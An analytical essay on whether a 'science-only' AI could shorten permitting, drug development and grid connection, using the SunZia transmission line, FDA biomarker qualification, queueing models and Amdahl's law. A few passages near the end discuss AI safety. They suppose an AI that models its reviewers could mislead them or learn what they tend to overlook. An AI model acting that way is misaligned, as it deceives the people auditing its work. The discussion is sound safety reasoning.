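Lawsuits continued after construction began. In January 2024, the Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two nonprofit groups sued over the route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley, which the tribes regard as a cultural landscape. A judge refused to halt construction and dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in May 2025, when the line was nearly finished.

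### Where the 17 years went

From the start of the first review to full operation took 205 months:

| Period | Months | Main work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 to June 2013 | 49 | First review and the start of the military dispute | Technical and human-facing |
| June 2013 to January 2015 | 19 | Settling that dispute, the agreement on historic sites and BLM's decision | Mostly human-facing |
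| January 2015 to September 2016 | 20 | Arizona's approval and the right-of-way | Mostly human-facing |
| September 2016 to March 2020 | 42 | Talks with the military and landowners, New Mexico's dismissal and redesign | Mostly human-facing |
| March 2020 to June 2021 | 15 | Revising the new application and preparing the second review | Technical and human-facing |
| June 2021 to February 2023 | 20 | Second review | Technical and human-facing |
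| February to September 2023 | 7 | Formal protests, BLM's decision and the new right-of-way | Mostly human-facing |
| September 2023 to June 2026 | 33 | Construction and testing | Physical waiting |

The mostly human-facing periods account for 88 months, or 43 per cent of the total. Construction and testing account for 16 per cent, and the other 41 per cent is a mixture of technical and human-facing work.

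BLM recorded enough dates during the second review to show roughly how the 20 months were spent. BLM and its contractors spent about six months doing studies and writing a draft, and at least three more revising it after the public had commented. Other agencies spent up to seven months checking the two versions, and the public had four months in total to comment. Technical work therefore took roughly nine of the 20 months, and perhaps more if the other agencies finished their checks early. If it took the same share of all the mixed periods, it would total about 38 months, or nearly a fifth of the 17 years. This is a rough guess, because the first review covered the whole route and probably needed more analysis.

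The division also leaves out the search for customers and lenders, which BLM's permit records don't cover. Some of the 42 months after the first right-of-way may have been spent on that search. Pattern eventually raised $11 billion for the line and its wind farms, according to *Wind to Wire*, an account by DNV, one of Pattern's contractors.

After BLM approved the new route, paperwork caused a short delay. The Federal Permitting Dashboard, which tracks large projects, lists 26 April 2023 as the original target date for the right-of-way. BLM missed it by seven weeks, partly because staff were still preparing the offer letter and its attachments.

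### Habitat, noise, views and routes

Biologists model an animal's habitat from places where people have found the animal. A program identifies which elevations, plants and soils occur at those places, then maps similar land elsewhere. The biologists then lay the project's towers and roads over the map and measure the overlap. For the Sonoran desert tortoise, BLM calculated that SunZia would affect less than 0.1 per cent of about 129,000 acres of lower-priority habitat near the line. BLM also told builders to work in the tortoises' habitat mainly between November and March, when the animals are usually underground, unless a monitor was present.

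A science-only AI could do this modelling, but it couldn't change when the animals are present to be surveyed. Yellow-billed cuckoos, for example, visit the area only in the warmer months to breed, so a surveyor who misses the season has to wait until the next year. Some effects on habitat also depend on how people behave. New access roads can attract off-road drivers, who crush plants, and somebody has to assume how many will come.

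Noise is easier to calculate. Over open ground, the noise of a single machine falls with distance roughly as follows:

L = L₀ − 20 × log₁₀(d ÷ d₀)

L₀ is the level in decibels at distance d₀, and L is the level at distance d. A digger's noise that measures 85 decibels at 15 metres would measure about 61 at 240 metres. A power line can also crackle in damp weather. Because the line is long, its noise fades more slowly, by about 3 decibels rather than the digger's 6 each time the distance doubles.

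A program can determine whether a person would see a tower by checking whether a hill blocks the straight line between them, but officials have to decide how much the view matters. BLM assessed SunZia from 67 viewpoints and produced 21 simulated views. It concluded that part of the line could substantially interfere with the purpose of El Camino Real, a historic trail, but approved the route anyway.

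Route optimisation software combines all this information. It divides a map into small squares, gives each a cost and finds the cheapest chain of squares between the two ends of the line. Someone has to put a price on habitat and homes to include them in the cost. Suppose there are three possible routes and two sets of prices. The first set counts each kilometre of habitat as $2 million and each nearby home as $1 million. The second counts each kilometre of habitat as $10 million and each nearby home as $0.2 million.

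| Route | Construction | Habitat crossed | Homes nearby | Total if homes matter more | Total if habitat matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the river | $400m | 30 km | 20 | $480m | $704m |
| Along the ridge | $450m | 10 km | 120 | $590m | $574m |
| Beside an existing line | $430m | 8 km | 18 | $464m | $514m |

If the planners know only the first two routes, residents will favour the river and conservationists the ridge. More computing can't settle that disagreement, because the choice depends on how much weight each group's concerns are given. But both groups prefer the third route, and a science-only AI might find it by searching more widely.

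### Comments, consultation and land agreements

The public's part in a review begins with scoping, when an agency asks people what it should study. In 2021, BLM held three online meetings for SunZia's second review and received 186 submissions, which staff divided into 835 comments. Of these, 137 concerned wildlife, 101 concerned alternatives to the plan, and 167 were outside the review's scope. In 2022, BLM held three more meetings on its draft and received another 609 comments. It had to consider each one and publish a response. Nine people or groups then filed formal protests. BLM found valid issues in three of the protests but denied all three.

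Federal agencies also have to consult tribes as governments, separately from the public. BLM contacted 29 tribes about the new route in December 2020. Before publishing the final statement, it gave 16 of them early access, and three replied. The San Carlos Apache agreed with the report but deferred to the Tohono O'odham, which had declined to sign the earlier agreement. The other tribes' silence doesn't mean they were satisfied, so BLM couldn't have settled the matter by sending its documents faster.

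SunZia's developers had to negotiate with landowners at the same time. BLM would not let them start construction on its land until they had permission for the rest of the route. A single landowner who refused could therefore delay construction even if every study was complete.

### What PermitAI does

The best-documented AI tools for environmental review come from PermitAI, a project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Its staff have collected more than 140,000 past review documents and built tools that use them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI*, a set of slides by the developers, gives these savings:

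| Tool | What it does | Saving in working time |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA | Find and summarise past reviews | About 50% |
| CommentNEPA | Splits letters into comments and sorts them by subject | 94% on average |
| WriteNEPA | Drafts sections of a review | Up to about 15% |
| EngageNEPA | Lists public meetings and comment periods | No figure |

None of these figures measures elapsed time. CommentNEPA can process more than 2,500 comments an hour, so it could have sorted the 609 comments on SunZia's draft in about 15 minutes, but the public would still have had 90 days to submit them.

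The drafting figure has the clearest basis. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test the laboratory worked on with OpenAI, using 102 writing tasks taken from published statements. Nineteen specialists who had drafted such statements created the tasks and judged that AI agents could save one to five hours on each subsection. TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work* reports that the agents ran on models such as GPT-5, so current models would probably do better.

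The tools work mainly from existing documents, which is convenient but can also be a weakness. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting*, by a campaign group, points out that PermitAI does not record whether a court later found an old review inadequate. An agency could therefore copy a method that a court has already rejected.

PermitAI's results are a poor guide to what a science-only AI could do with public comments, because its tools are language models. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) explains that CommentNEPA reads each letter, identifies the writer's concerns and sorts them. A rancher might write that his family has watered cattle at a spring since 1911 and that nobody from the agency has ever driven out to see it. A program that looks for keywords would file the letter under "water", but the rancher may mainly be angry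 that officials have ignored him, and may want a visit more than a hydrology report. To recognise this, a program needs a human model, meaning some idea of what people mean and want.

Answering the letter needs even more of one, because a good reply has to address what the rancher cares about and may also have to satisfy a judge who reads it two years later.

An AI can model tortoise habitat without understanding why people act as they do. A biologist can check whether tortoises live on a hillside by going there to look. Hikers report more animals near paths than in remote places, which skews the data, but the AI can correct for this with a map of the paths, without working out why people walk there.

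A science-only AI could still help with the rancher's letter if an official read it first and asked the AI whether moving a tower 200 metres would protect the spring. The AI could answer within minutes, but the official would then have to write back and perhaps drive out to the ranch.

### Faster reviews since 2025

The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) has the latest official government-wide figures. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from the opening notice to the final statement was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41 per cent took two years or less. The council did not identify what caused the delays.

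Low-carbon energy projects have taken longer. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) used PermitAI's documents on such projects, mostly from 2010 to 2025, and found a median of 33 months from the start of a full review to the decision. The median for solar projects was 21 months. But 91 per cent of federal actions on energy, many of them small or administrative, needed no detailed review.

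Zapatka and Landau also found that agencies finish statements faster when they can build on an earlier, broader study. These took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones, though the samples were small and the figures exclude the time spent on the earlier study. SunZia's second review built on its first and took 711 days to reach a decision.

In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for most full reviews. A July 2025 law lets applicants pay 125 per cent of a review's cost to have it finished in one year, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*. The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its rules for reviews, which had bound every agency, and made the change final in January 2026 (Gerard, 2026, *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*).

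In May 2025, the Supreme Court made environmental reviews easier to defend. It ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that agencies have to study only the project under review, not the effects of other projects that might follow. Soraghan (2026), in *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*, notes that under the ruling, even a flawed environmental impact statement may not be enough reason for a judge to overturn an approval.

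The early effects seem large but are hard to measure. A White House spokesperson told Soraghan that the Interior Department, which includes BLM, now completes full statements within 28 days. Alex Herrgott, a former federal permitting official who now helps companies get permits, said developers were reaching the draft stage 30 to 50 per cent faster. But Ted Boling, another former official, said the government had not released enough data to show whether permitting was faster overall.

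Much of the time is saved in the steps that involve people, such as public comment. A 90-day comment period cannot fit into a 28-day review, and Soraghan reports that agencies often no longer ask for comments. In December 2025, two environmental groups sued over nine mining, oil and gas projects that the Interior Department had reviewed without public participation. For gas pipelines, the average time between the end of the environmental review and federal approval fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 under President Trump. Faster analysis cannot explain that drop, because the review was already complete.

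Congress may go further. The Senate passed another permitting bill on 19 November 2026 (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*), but the House still had to approve it. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) describes tighter deadlines for reviews and narrower rights to challenge them in court.

### Can better analysis settle objections?

SunZia's reroute is good evidence that technical work can shorten a dispute. During the first review, BLM rejected routes through the Sevilleta National Wildlife Refuge because the refuge's deed prohibits new commercial uses. It did not consider putting SunZia's wires on the same towers as two lines that already crossed the refuge. SunZia later proposed this. The change kept the line away from the missile range and disturbed less new land, and conservation groups supported it. SunZia also studied sandhill cranes, moved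 the line to where it would disturb them least, and agreed to light the wires so the birds could see them.

In 2010, a science-only AI could have suggested sharing the towers. If everyone had accepted that route then, SunZia might have avoided much of the second application, which took more than three years from filing to right-of-way. That is several times what SunZia would have saved if the second review's calculations had been instant.

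But nobody had a strong reason to look for such a route in 2011, when the Defense Department had said the existing one was acceptable with changes. Part of the final route follows a newer line that did not exist then. The two utilities that owned the older lines and the agency that runs the refuge would also have had to agree. SunZia would probably still have needed some changes to its right-of-way to add access roads and settle problems with landowners.

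The earlier plan to bury five miles of the line is weaker evidence. MIT Lincoln Laboratory finished its study in March 2014, and the two sides reached a compromise two months later, so the study probably helped. But within four years they were negotiating again. The study could not determine what the military would later want to test.

More thorough statements may also prevent lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, reported that agencies that spent longer on their reviews tended to win more often in court. The Forest Service, which prepared its reviews quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to be sued. If an AI could do careful analysis quickly, agencies might get the same protection without the delay. However, the Forest Service may be sued more often because of what it decides, such as where companies can log, rather than how fast it works.

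Other parts of SunZia's history support the opposite view, that objections are about values, fairness and trust. To avoid conflicts with landowners, BLM chose a longer local route in three places, even though it disturbed more ground. A program that minimised environmental damage would have chosen the shorter routes. In the San Pedro Valley, the tribes argued that the government had not properly consulted them about a landscape that matters to them. A better habitat map would not resolve that complaint. Changing the route might have, but only if planners had understood early enough what the tribes valued and been willing to move the line.

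The two views fit different objections. The military wanted to keep its flight paths clear, and conservationists wanted to protect cranes. Both could state their needs in physical terms, so engineers could search for a route that met them. For SunZia, the military's objection caused more delay than any other that BLM recorded, so better technical work could have mattered more than you would guess from the number of public meetings. It would have mattered much less to people who didn't want the line in the valley at all, or who didn't trust the government to listen.

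Political decisions can override the analysis. Gerard found that the Interior Department's faster reviews since 2025 have not extended to wind and solar power, and Soraghan describes the administration's efforts to block wind projects. If SunZia's wind farms had needed new federal approval in 2026, even a flawless study of the cranes might not have been enough to get it.

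## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

The table sorts the main tasks from the six cases and gives a judgement of whether each is on the critical path of a typical project.

| Case | Task | Class | Usually on the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Power-flow and contingency runs | Technical task | Yes in the first phase, less clearly later |
| Grid connection | Building the base model | Mixed task | Yes |
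| Grid connection | Building upgrades | Physical waiting | Often |
| Grid connection | Decision points and agreements | Human-facing task | Yes |
| Drug toxicity | Forecasting a study's result | Technical task | Only if the forecast replaces a study that holds up a trial |
| Drug toxicity | Limits on who may join early trials | Mixed task | No |
| Drug toxicity | Animal studies before the first human dose | Physical waiting | Yes |
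| Drug toxicity | Two-year rat study | Physical waiting | Seldom |
| Drug toxicity | Regulators' acceptance of a forecast | Human-facing task | Only for a company that relies on it |
| Clinical trial | Statistical analysis | Technical task | Yes, but it is short |
| Clinical trial | Choosing the number of patients | Mixed task | Yes, but it is short |
| Clinical trial | Treatment and follow-up | Physical waiting | Yes |
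| Clinical trial | Recruitment | Human-facing task | Yes |
| Manufacture | Chip design checks | Technical task | Yes, but they are short |
| Manufacture | Drug formulation | Mixed task | Only if the recipe changes late |
| Manufacture | Making masks and chips | Physical waiting | Yes |
| Manufacture | Drug shelf-life tests | Physical waiting | Only if the product changes late |
| Manufacture | Supplier contracts and inspections | Human-facing task | Sometimes |
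| Reactor licence | Accident calculations | Technical task | Yes, if unfinished when the company applies |
| Reactor licence | Probabilistic risk assessment | Mixed task | Sometimes |
| Reactor licence | Tests of new parts and materials | Physical waiting | Yes, for new designs |
| Reactor licence | The NRC's review and the owner's decision to build | Human-facing task | Yes |
| Transmission line | Habitat and noise studies | Technical task | Partly |
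| Transmission line | Effects of new access roads | Mixed task | Seldom |
| Transmission line | Construction | Physical waiting | Yes |
| Transmission line | Consultation, permits and land agreements | Human-facing task | Yes |

Technical tasks are on the critical path in most of the cases, but they are often short compared with the waiting and negotiation around them. Mixed tasks are usually quick too, but a wrong assumption in one can cause a long delay because it sets the size of a later task. For example, a statistician can put an assumed dropout rate into a formula in a minute, but if the rate is too low, the trial may run more than a year longer than planned.

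The cases differ most in who decides whether a calculation is good enough. A chip factory checks layouts against its own rules, so a layout that passes can go straight to the mask makers. A drug regulator has to decide whether to trust a method someone else developed. For a power line, there may be no standard that everyone affected accepts.

### Acceptance can take longer than the prediction

FDA's programme for qualifying biomarkers provides some of the best data on how long acceptance takes. A biomarker is a measurement that indicates a patient's health or response to treatment, such as bone density. The applicant sends FDA a letter of intent, then a plan for proving that the biomarker works, and finally the full evidence. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) collected the dates of these steps for projects in FDA's database. They work for Friends of Cancer Research,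 an advocacy group pressing for changes to the programme. The group's summary, *Data-Driven Insights*, also gives FDA's target for the last step.

| Step | FDA's target | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter | 3 months | Median of 6 months, or 13.4 for the 12 projects submitted after November 2020 |
| Applicant prepares the plan | None | Median of 32 months, or 47 for surrogate endpoints |
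| FDA reviews the plan | 6 or 7 months (accounts differ) | Median of 14 months |
| FDA reviews the full evidence | 10 months | 23 months for GLDH |

GLDH is an enzyme that helps doctors tell liver damage from muscle damage, since both can raise the usual liver markers. FDA received the full evidence for the test in December 2023 and qualified it in November 2025, according to its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025). FDA took nearly as long to review bone density. By July 2025, FDA's qualification programme had accepted 61 projects and qualified only eight biomarkers, the latest in 2018. FDA then qualified three more in the last two months of 2025, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*.

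These times give a rough idea of how long FDA's process could take for an AI tool that predicts liver damage by comparing a new drug's structure with those of older drugs. The tool can presumably assess a drug in minutes. It is in a different FDA programme with similar steps, and FDA has accepted its letter of intent, the first of three steps. If the next two steps took the median times and the last took as long as for GLDH, the tool would need another 69 months, plus the time to gather the full evidence.

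Some of this delay comes from technical work. A science-only AI could help applicants design their studies and analyse the data, which might shorten the 32 months they spend on a plan. But Collins and colleagues point out that the programme has no funding of its own, and that evidence for widely useful endpoints typically has to come from several companies.

Proof is also slow when the prediction concerns something slow, as with the two-year rat study.

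The 69-month delay matters less if many companies can use the method afterwards. Over 100 drugs, it averages about three weeks per drug. However, the first few companies would have to wait or run the old test as well. A developer who improves an AI tool every few months may also have to show that each new version still works, so regulators could approve a version that is years out of date.

### Fixed periods and the next delay

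Fixed-length periods, such as PJM's 30-day decision points, limit how much time faster calculation can save. According to Militello, PJM published the second-phase results of its Transition Cycle 2 on a Friday in June 2026 and opened the decision point the following Monday. With faster studies, the decision point would have opened earlier but still lasted 30 days.

Faster studies may save no time if the next step has to wait for a particular event. Modo Energy (2025), an analytics firm, reports that PJM paused the previous cycle for three months between Phases II and III, until it had completed agreements for an earlier group of projects. Finishing the Phase II studies sooner would only have made the pause longer.

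A project that gets through one delay often meets another. Campbell and colleagues conclude that local permits, construction of upgrades and shortages of electrical equipment are becoming "just as binding" as the connection process. PJM says that some of its projects with signed agreements are not going ahead. Faster studies could make the equipment shortage worse for a while, because more developers would order transformers at the same time.

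This makes it hard to judge an improvement by testing it alone. Speeding up only the study or only the permits may save little time and so appear useless, even though speeding up both could save a year.

### Congestion at human reviewers

Reviewers can become a bottleneck well before applicants send them more work than they can do. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 files a month and takes them in order. Files arrive at random at a steady average rate. Most reviews are short and a few are very long, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue, and the average time from a file's arrival to the decision is:

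Months in the system = 1 ÷ (10 − files arriving per month)

| Files arriving per month | Average time in the system | Average number of files in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 1 |
| 8 | Half a month | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 |

In every row, the reviewer spends an average of three days on each file, and the rest of the time is waiting. A reviewer who is busy 95 per cent of the time has very little time to catch up after a difficult file.

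A science-only AI could make this congestion worse by helping applicants. If they prepared files faster and arrivals rose from 8 to 9.5 a month, the reviewer would receive 19 per cent more files, and the average file would take four times as long to get through review. Longer files would also cause delays. If extra calculations reduced the number of files the reviewer could handle from 10 a month to 9, the average time would double with arrivals still at 8 a month.

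The AI could also help the reviewer, for example by checking the calculations in each file. If 9.5 files arrive each month, a reviewer who could handle 12 a month instead of 10 would cut the average time from two months to 12 days. Hiring a second reviewer to share the queue would cut it to about four days.

Real offices differ from this model. If every review took exactly the same time, the two months would fall to about one. The averages also assume that arrivals have been steady for years, so a brief rush would do less harm. PJM studies its projects in batches, so the formula does not apply to its cycles.

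There are signs of the same problem in practice. Campbell and colleagues report that the Texas grid operator had no backlog of studies for new plants in April 2026. But large electricity users were filing so many connection requests that they could delay the new plants, because the same staff handle both kinds of request. Congestion might also explain why the FDA has taken longer to review recent biomarker letters, though the published review times do not show how much work the reviewers had.

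### Numbers about people and models of people

In many mixed tasks, a measured number can replace a human model without bringing back the risks that led people to leave human models out. For example, if a statistician tells a science-only AI that 17 per cent of patients drop out of a trial each year, the AI doesn't learn why they drop out or anything that would help it mislead the statistician.

The substitution fails when nobody has measured the behaviour. Operator error, for example, can't be measured if the control room doesn't exist yet. The substitution also fails when people respond to the design. Suppose planners count 40,000 metro passengers in the morning peak, when trains run every six minutes. The AI proposes a train every three minutes, and the better service attracts another 10,000 people. The AI has designed the line for too few passengers, although the original count was accurate.

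Rule changes can also make old numbers misleading. Campbell and colleagues found that developers withdrew from grid queues at higher rates in 2024 and 2025, partly because of reforms, so an AI that relied on earlier rates would have overestimated how many would stay. The researchers could not tell whether the projects leaving were the weakest or just those with the most risk-averse owners. Developers who stay can also face unexpected costs. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Denies Complaint Against PJM's Transition Cycle No. 1 Process* (2026) describes a restudy that raised two projects' upgrade costs by 75 and 58 per cent after the last decision point.

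An average rate of agreement is least useful when everyone has to agree. Suppose a power line crosses the land of 100 owners, and each has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 agree is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The developer needs to know which owners will refuse and what might change their minds, which the 95 per cent figure doesn't show.

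Planners could solve the metro problem by giving the AI more numbers, such as how many passengers to expect at each train frequency. They could then add fares, districts and ages. At some point the data become a human model, but there is no obvious cutoff. In a conversation published in 2021, the DeepMind safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested to Garrabrant that they treat human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. A sensible test is whether the extra information would help the AI predict or influence the people who check its work. A table of passenger numbers would hardly help it do that, but a program that predicts how each resident will react to a proposal might.

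### Writing for a reviewer

A science-only AI may be able to write a complete application without a model of the person who will read it. FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* lists what a letter of intent should contain, including the need for the biomarker, its intended use and how laboratories will measure it. The AI could follow that list without imagining who will read the letter. PJM already automates some of its study report writing, according to the American Public Power Association.

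Writing readably takes some knowledge of readers in general. People can give the AI much of this knowledge as rules, such as defining each term and putting the conclusion first. The rules help less when a reviewer asks an unclear question. "Please justify the valve assumption" could mean that the reviewer wants more data or is hinting that the design needs to change. An engineer who has worked with the reviewer might know which, and could call to check.

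Persuasion is different because it works by predicting the reader's reaction, which brings back the audit problem that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Regulators might therefore trust a calculation more, and perhaps accept it sooner, if it came from an AI that could not predict their reactions. This is speculative, since no regulator has had such a system to judge.

A company could have the science-only AI produce the calculations, with their inputs and uncertainties, and have a person or a separate language model write the text around them. Reviewers could then rerun the calculations without relying on the prose. Officials would still handle replies to public comments. The developers would also have to be careful about training the AI on past applications and their outcomes, because it could learn what reviewers tend to overlook along with useful technical lessons.

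### Can people specify the tasks?

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves worried that AI without human models might not be very useful. Even if an AI could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to work out how to use that ability to improve people's lives. They also thought that copying human thinking might be the best way to perform well on some tasks.

They were also concerned about specification, because people tend to leave out things they care about when they write down a goal. Suppose transit planners ask an AI for the shortest total travel time within a budget. The AI might remove most of the seats to fit more passengers into each train, and skip the stop outside a hospital because few people use it. The planners never mentioned seats or hospitals because any human designer would have known to consider them. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices allow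 about a million designs, and the AI can't tell which options people would prefer on the ones the planners forgot.

Fast calculation makes such mistakes quicker to fix. The planners can look at a design, add a rule about seats and have a new design the same day, but they can only correct the flaws they notice.

The third worry was implicit human models. Data for a transit system show where people live and when they travel, so an AI could learn about them without anyone intending it to. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Technical rules also carry information about people. For example, PJM refunds some deposits when a developer's costs rise by more than a set amount, which suggests how much risk developers will tolerate. A strict ban would allow only data that would look the same if another species had built the AI. Much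 of chemistry might pass, but a reactor application would not, because it has to meet limits that people chose.

Garrabrant and Shah discussed how much an AI would learn about people in this way. Shah thought it depended mainly on the task, since physics requires much less knowledge of people than marketing does. Garrabrant argued that the training method matters too, because an AI picks up information about the people judging it if they assess how it reasons as well as whether its answers are right. Shah accepted this point for physics. Garrabrant acknowledged that judging only the answers is also risky, because the AI may reach them by methods that nobody understands.

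Garrabrant thought it plausible that an AI could do advanced science without human models, and that this would be safer. Shah was somewhat more doubtful. AlphaFold shows that this approach can work in a single field, but Shah expected general scientific reasoning to be much easier to learn from people than from scratch. Both thought the approach as a whole was unlikely to succeed. Shah preferred to supervise AI that does model people, while Garrabrant was pessimistic about that too and wanted to keep another option open.

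One answer to the worries about usefulness and specification is that people can define the task and handle the human-facing part themselves. In several of the six cases, they have already defined much of the task. Chip factories have lists of design rules, PJM has a manual for its studies, and drug regulators publish the tests they expect. People wrote these rules over many years, often after something went wrong, so they cover many things that a planner starting from scratch would forget. The answer is much weaker for a power line, where residents and conservationists may disagree about what a good route is. Nobody can write a full specification until they settle that or an official decides for them.

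A company with a science-only AI would also be at a disadvantage against a competitor with a general AI. The competitor could use the same system to design a factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits, while the company with the science-only AI would need people to pass work back and forth. Those handovers might take only hours. The general AI's larger advantage would be anticipating objections, for example by warning a developer early that the military might want to keep a route clear. Neither AI could give a landowner's consent or make a regulator's decision, so both companies would still have to wait for those.

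## How much of the total time a science-only AI could reach

Waiting for decisions and consent limits how much time any AI can save, and a formula from computer engineering shows how strict that limit is. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share, while the rest takes as long as before. Engineers now write his argument as:

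S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of a project's elapsed time that an AI can speed up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. Only time on the critical path counts towards p.

If an AI can reach a fraction p of a project's elapsed time, it can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − p), even if it reduces that part to zero. An AI that can reach half of the elapsed time can therefore at most double the project's speed. To make the project ten times as fast, it has to reach at least 90 per cent.

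### A power plant

The system impact studies in PJM's Transition Cycle 1 took 455 days, and Interconnection.fyi's latest national median from application to operation is 4.8 years, or about 1,753 days. So p is 455 ÷ 1,753, or 26 per cent.

| Speed of the studies | Speed of the whole project | Years from application to operation |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 1 | 4.8 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.15 | 4.2 |
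| 10 times as fast | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| 100 times as fast | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| Instant | 1.35 | 3.6 |

The first tenfold speedup saves more than a year, but the next saves only about six weeks, so the owner of a solver that is already reasonably fast gains little by speeding it up further.

The two figures cover different groups of projects. Most of the projects in PJM's cycle are not yet running, while the plants in the national figure mostly applied under older rules. If PJM's projects take seven years from application to operation, the 455 days would be 18 per cent of the total, and instant studies would make the whole process 1.22 times as fast.

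The estimate is also generous because it counts all 455 days as calculation. The transmission owners' facilities studies run alongside the later system impact studies. If the facilities studies took as long as they do now, instant system impact studies would save 120 days in Phase I, 47 in Phase II and none in Phase III. Saving 167 days would make the project only 1.1 times as fast.

Amdahl's formula leaves the rest of the project unchanged, which may be too pessimistic. If faster studies also led to fewer withdrawals and restudies, the saving could exceed the 26 per cent.

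### From a chosen molecule to wide use

The equivalent estimate for a drug runs from when a company has identified a molecule to when the drug reaches 90 per cent of its peak annual sales, a rough sign that most of its eventual patients are taking it.

The work before human trials usually takes three to five years, according to *Preclinical Development of GT-14, a Novel Inhibitor of Gαi2 Protein*. This figure comes from a general remark in a paper about one cancer compound, so it is the least reliable number in the estimate.

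IQVIA's median of 10 years for trials in 2025 runs from the first human dose to approval, so it includes the regulator's review. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives FDA's median review time for novel drugs in 2024 as 11.7 months, which leaves about nine years for the trials and the gaps between them. Applied Clinical Trials reports a shorter total of 8.9 years in 2024, and RAPS reports that six regulators' median times for expedited reviews were also shorter, ranging from 223 to 251 days. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a longer average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials.

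After approval, someone has to agree to pay for the drug. EFPIA's *Patients in Europe waiting longer for new medicines as inequality grows* (2026) gives a median of 532 days from European approval to availability, ranging from 56 days in Germany to 1,201 in Romania. EFPIA attributes the delays to slow procedures, disagreements over evidence and tight health budgets. It represents drug companies, which would benefit from quicker payment, but the range between countries suggests that national decisions matter a great deal, since a drug's chemistry is the same in every country.

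Doctors and patients then take up the drug gradually. *Quantifying Market Trajectories* (Tendler, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) covers 391 American launches. The median drug took six years from launch to reach 90 per cent of peak sales. A quarter of the drugs took four years or less, and a quarter took eight or more. The slowest of the paper's four groups, which contained 28 per cent of the drugs, took a median of nine years. Sales of some of these drugs kept growing because companies found new uses for them.

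An older estimate in *Assessing the Financial Value of Decentralized Clinical Trials* gives a median of nine years to peak sales. It is longer partly because it measures the time to the peak rather than to 90 per cent of it.

| Years | Short case | Middle case | Long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before human trials | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Trials and the gaps between them | 8.2 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Regulator's review | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
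| Agreement to pay | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Uptake | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 16.1 | 21.5 | 28.1 |

Few drugs are quick or slow at every stage, so most should fall well inside this range. The table also combines European payment delays with American sales figures, which already include the effect of American insurers' delays. The total for a drug sold in the United States may therefore be about a year too long.

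Nobody has measured how much of each stage a science-only AI could speed up. The following percentages are judgements based on the tasks in each stage, applied to the middle case of 21.5 years:

| Share of each stage the AI could speed up | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before human trials (4 years) | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Trials and gaps (9 years) | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Regulator's review (1 year) | 0% | 10% | 25% |
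| Agreement to pay (1.5 years) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Uptake (6 years) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the total, p | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Total if that work runs ten times as fast | 20.7 years | 19.5 years | 17.3 years |
| Speed of the whole project | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Before human trials, the AI could predict how the body absorbs a drug and which formulations will stay stable, so chemists would need fewer rounds of experiments. It could not speed up animal dosing. For trials, the cautious estimate of 3 per cent is about three months of design, data checking and analysis. The middle estimate of 10 per cent also includes the time saved by needing fewer patients. The generous estimate of 25 per cent is more than two years, which is plausible only if regulators have already accepted an endpoint that can be measured sooner, as the FDA did with bone density.

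The middle percentages give a p of about 10 or 11 per cent in the short and long cases too. The estimate therefore depends much less on the length of a drug's timeline than on how far regulators let calculations replace testing.

The estimate also depends on its endpoint. Payment and uptake take 7.5 of the 21.5 years, so if the estimate stopped at approval, p would rise to 16 per cent and the AI would make development 1.16 times as fast.

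### More drugs or faster drugs

An AI can also increase the number of new medicines without making any of them arrive sooner. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a combined success rate of 10.8 per cent across the stages of clinical development. If each drug has a chance q of succeeding, companies need to test an average of 1 ÷ q drugs for every success, so raising q from 10 to 20 per cent would reduce that number from ten to five.

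Each of those five drugs still takes about ten years to get through trials and review. If the success rate doubled for drugs entering trials in 2027, most of the extra medicines would arrive around 2037.

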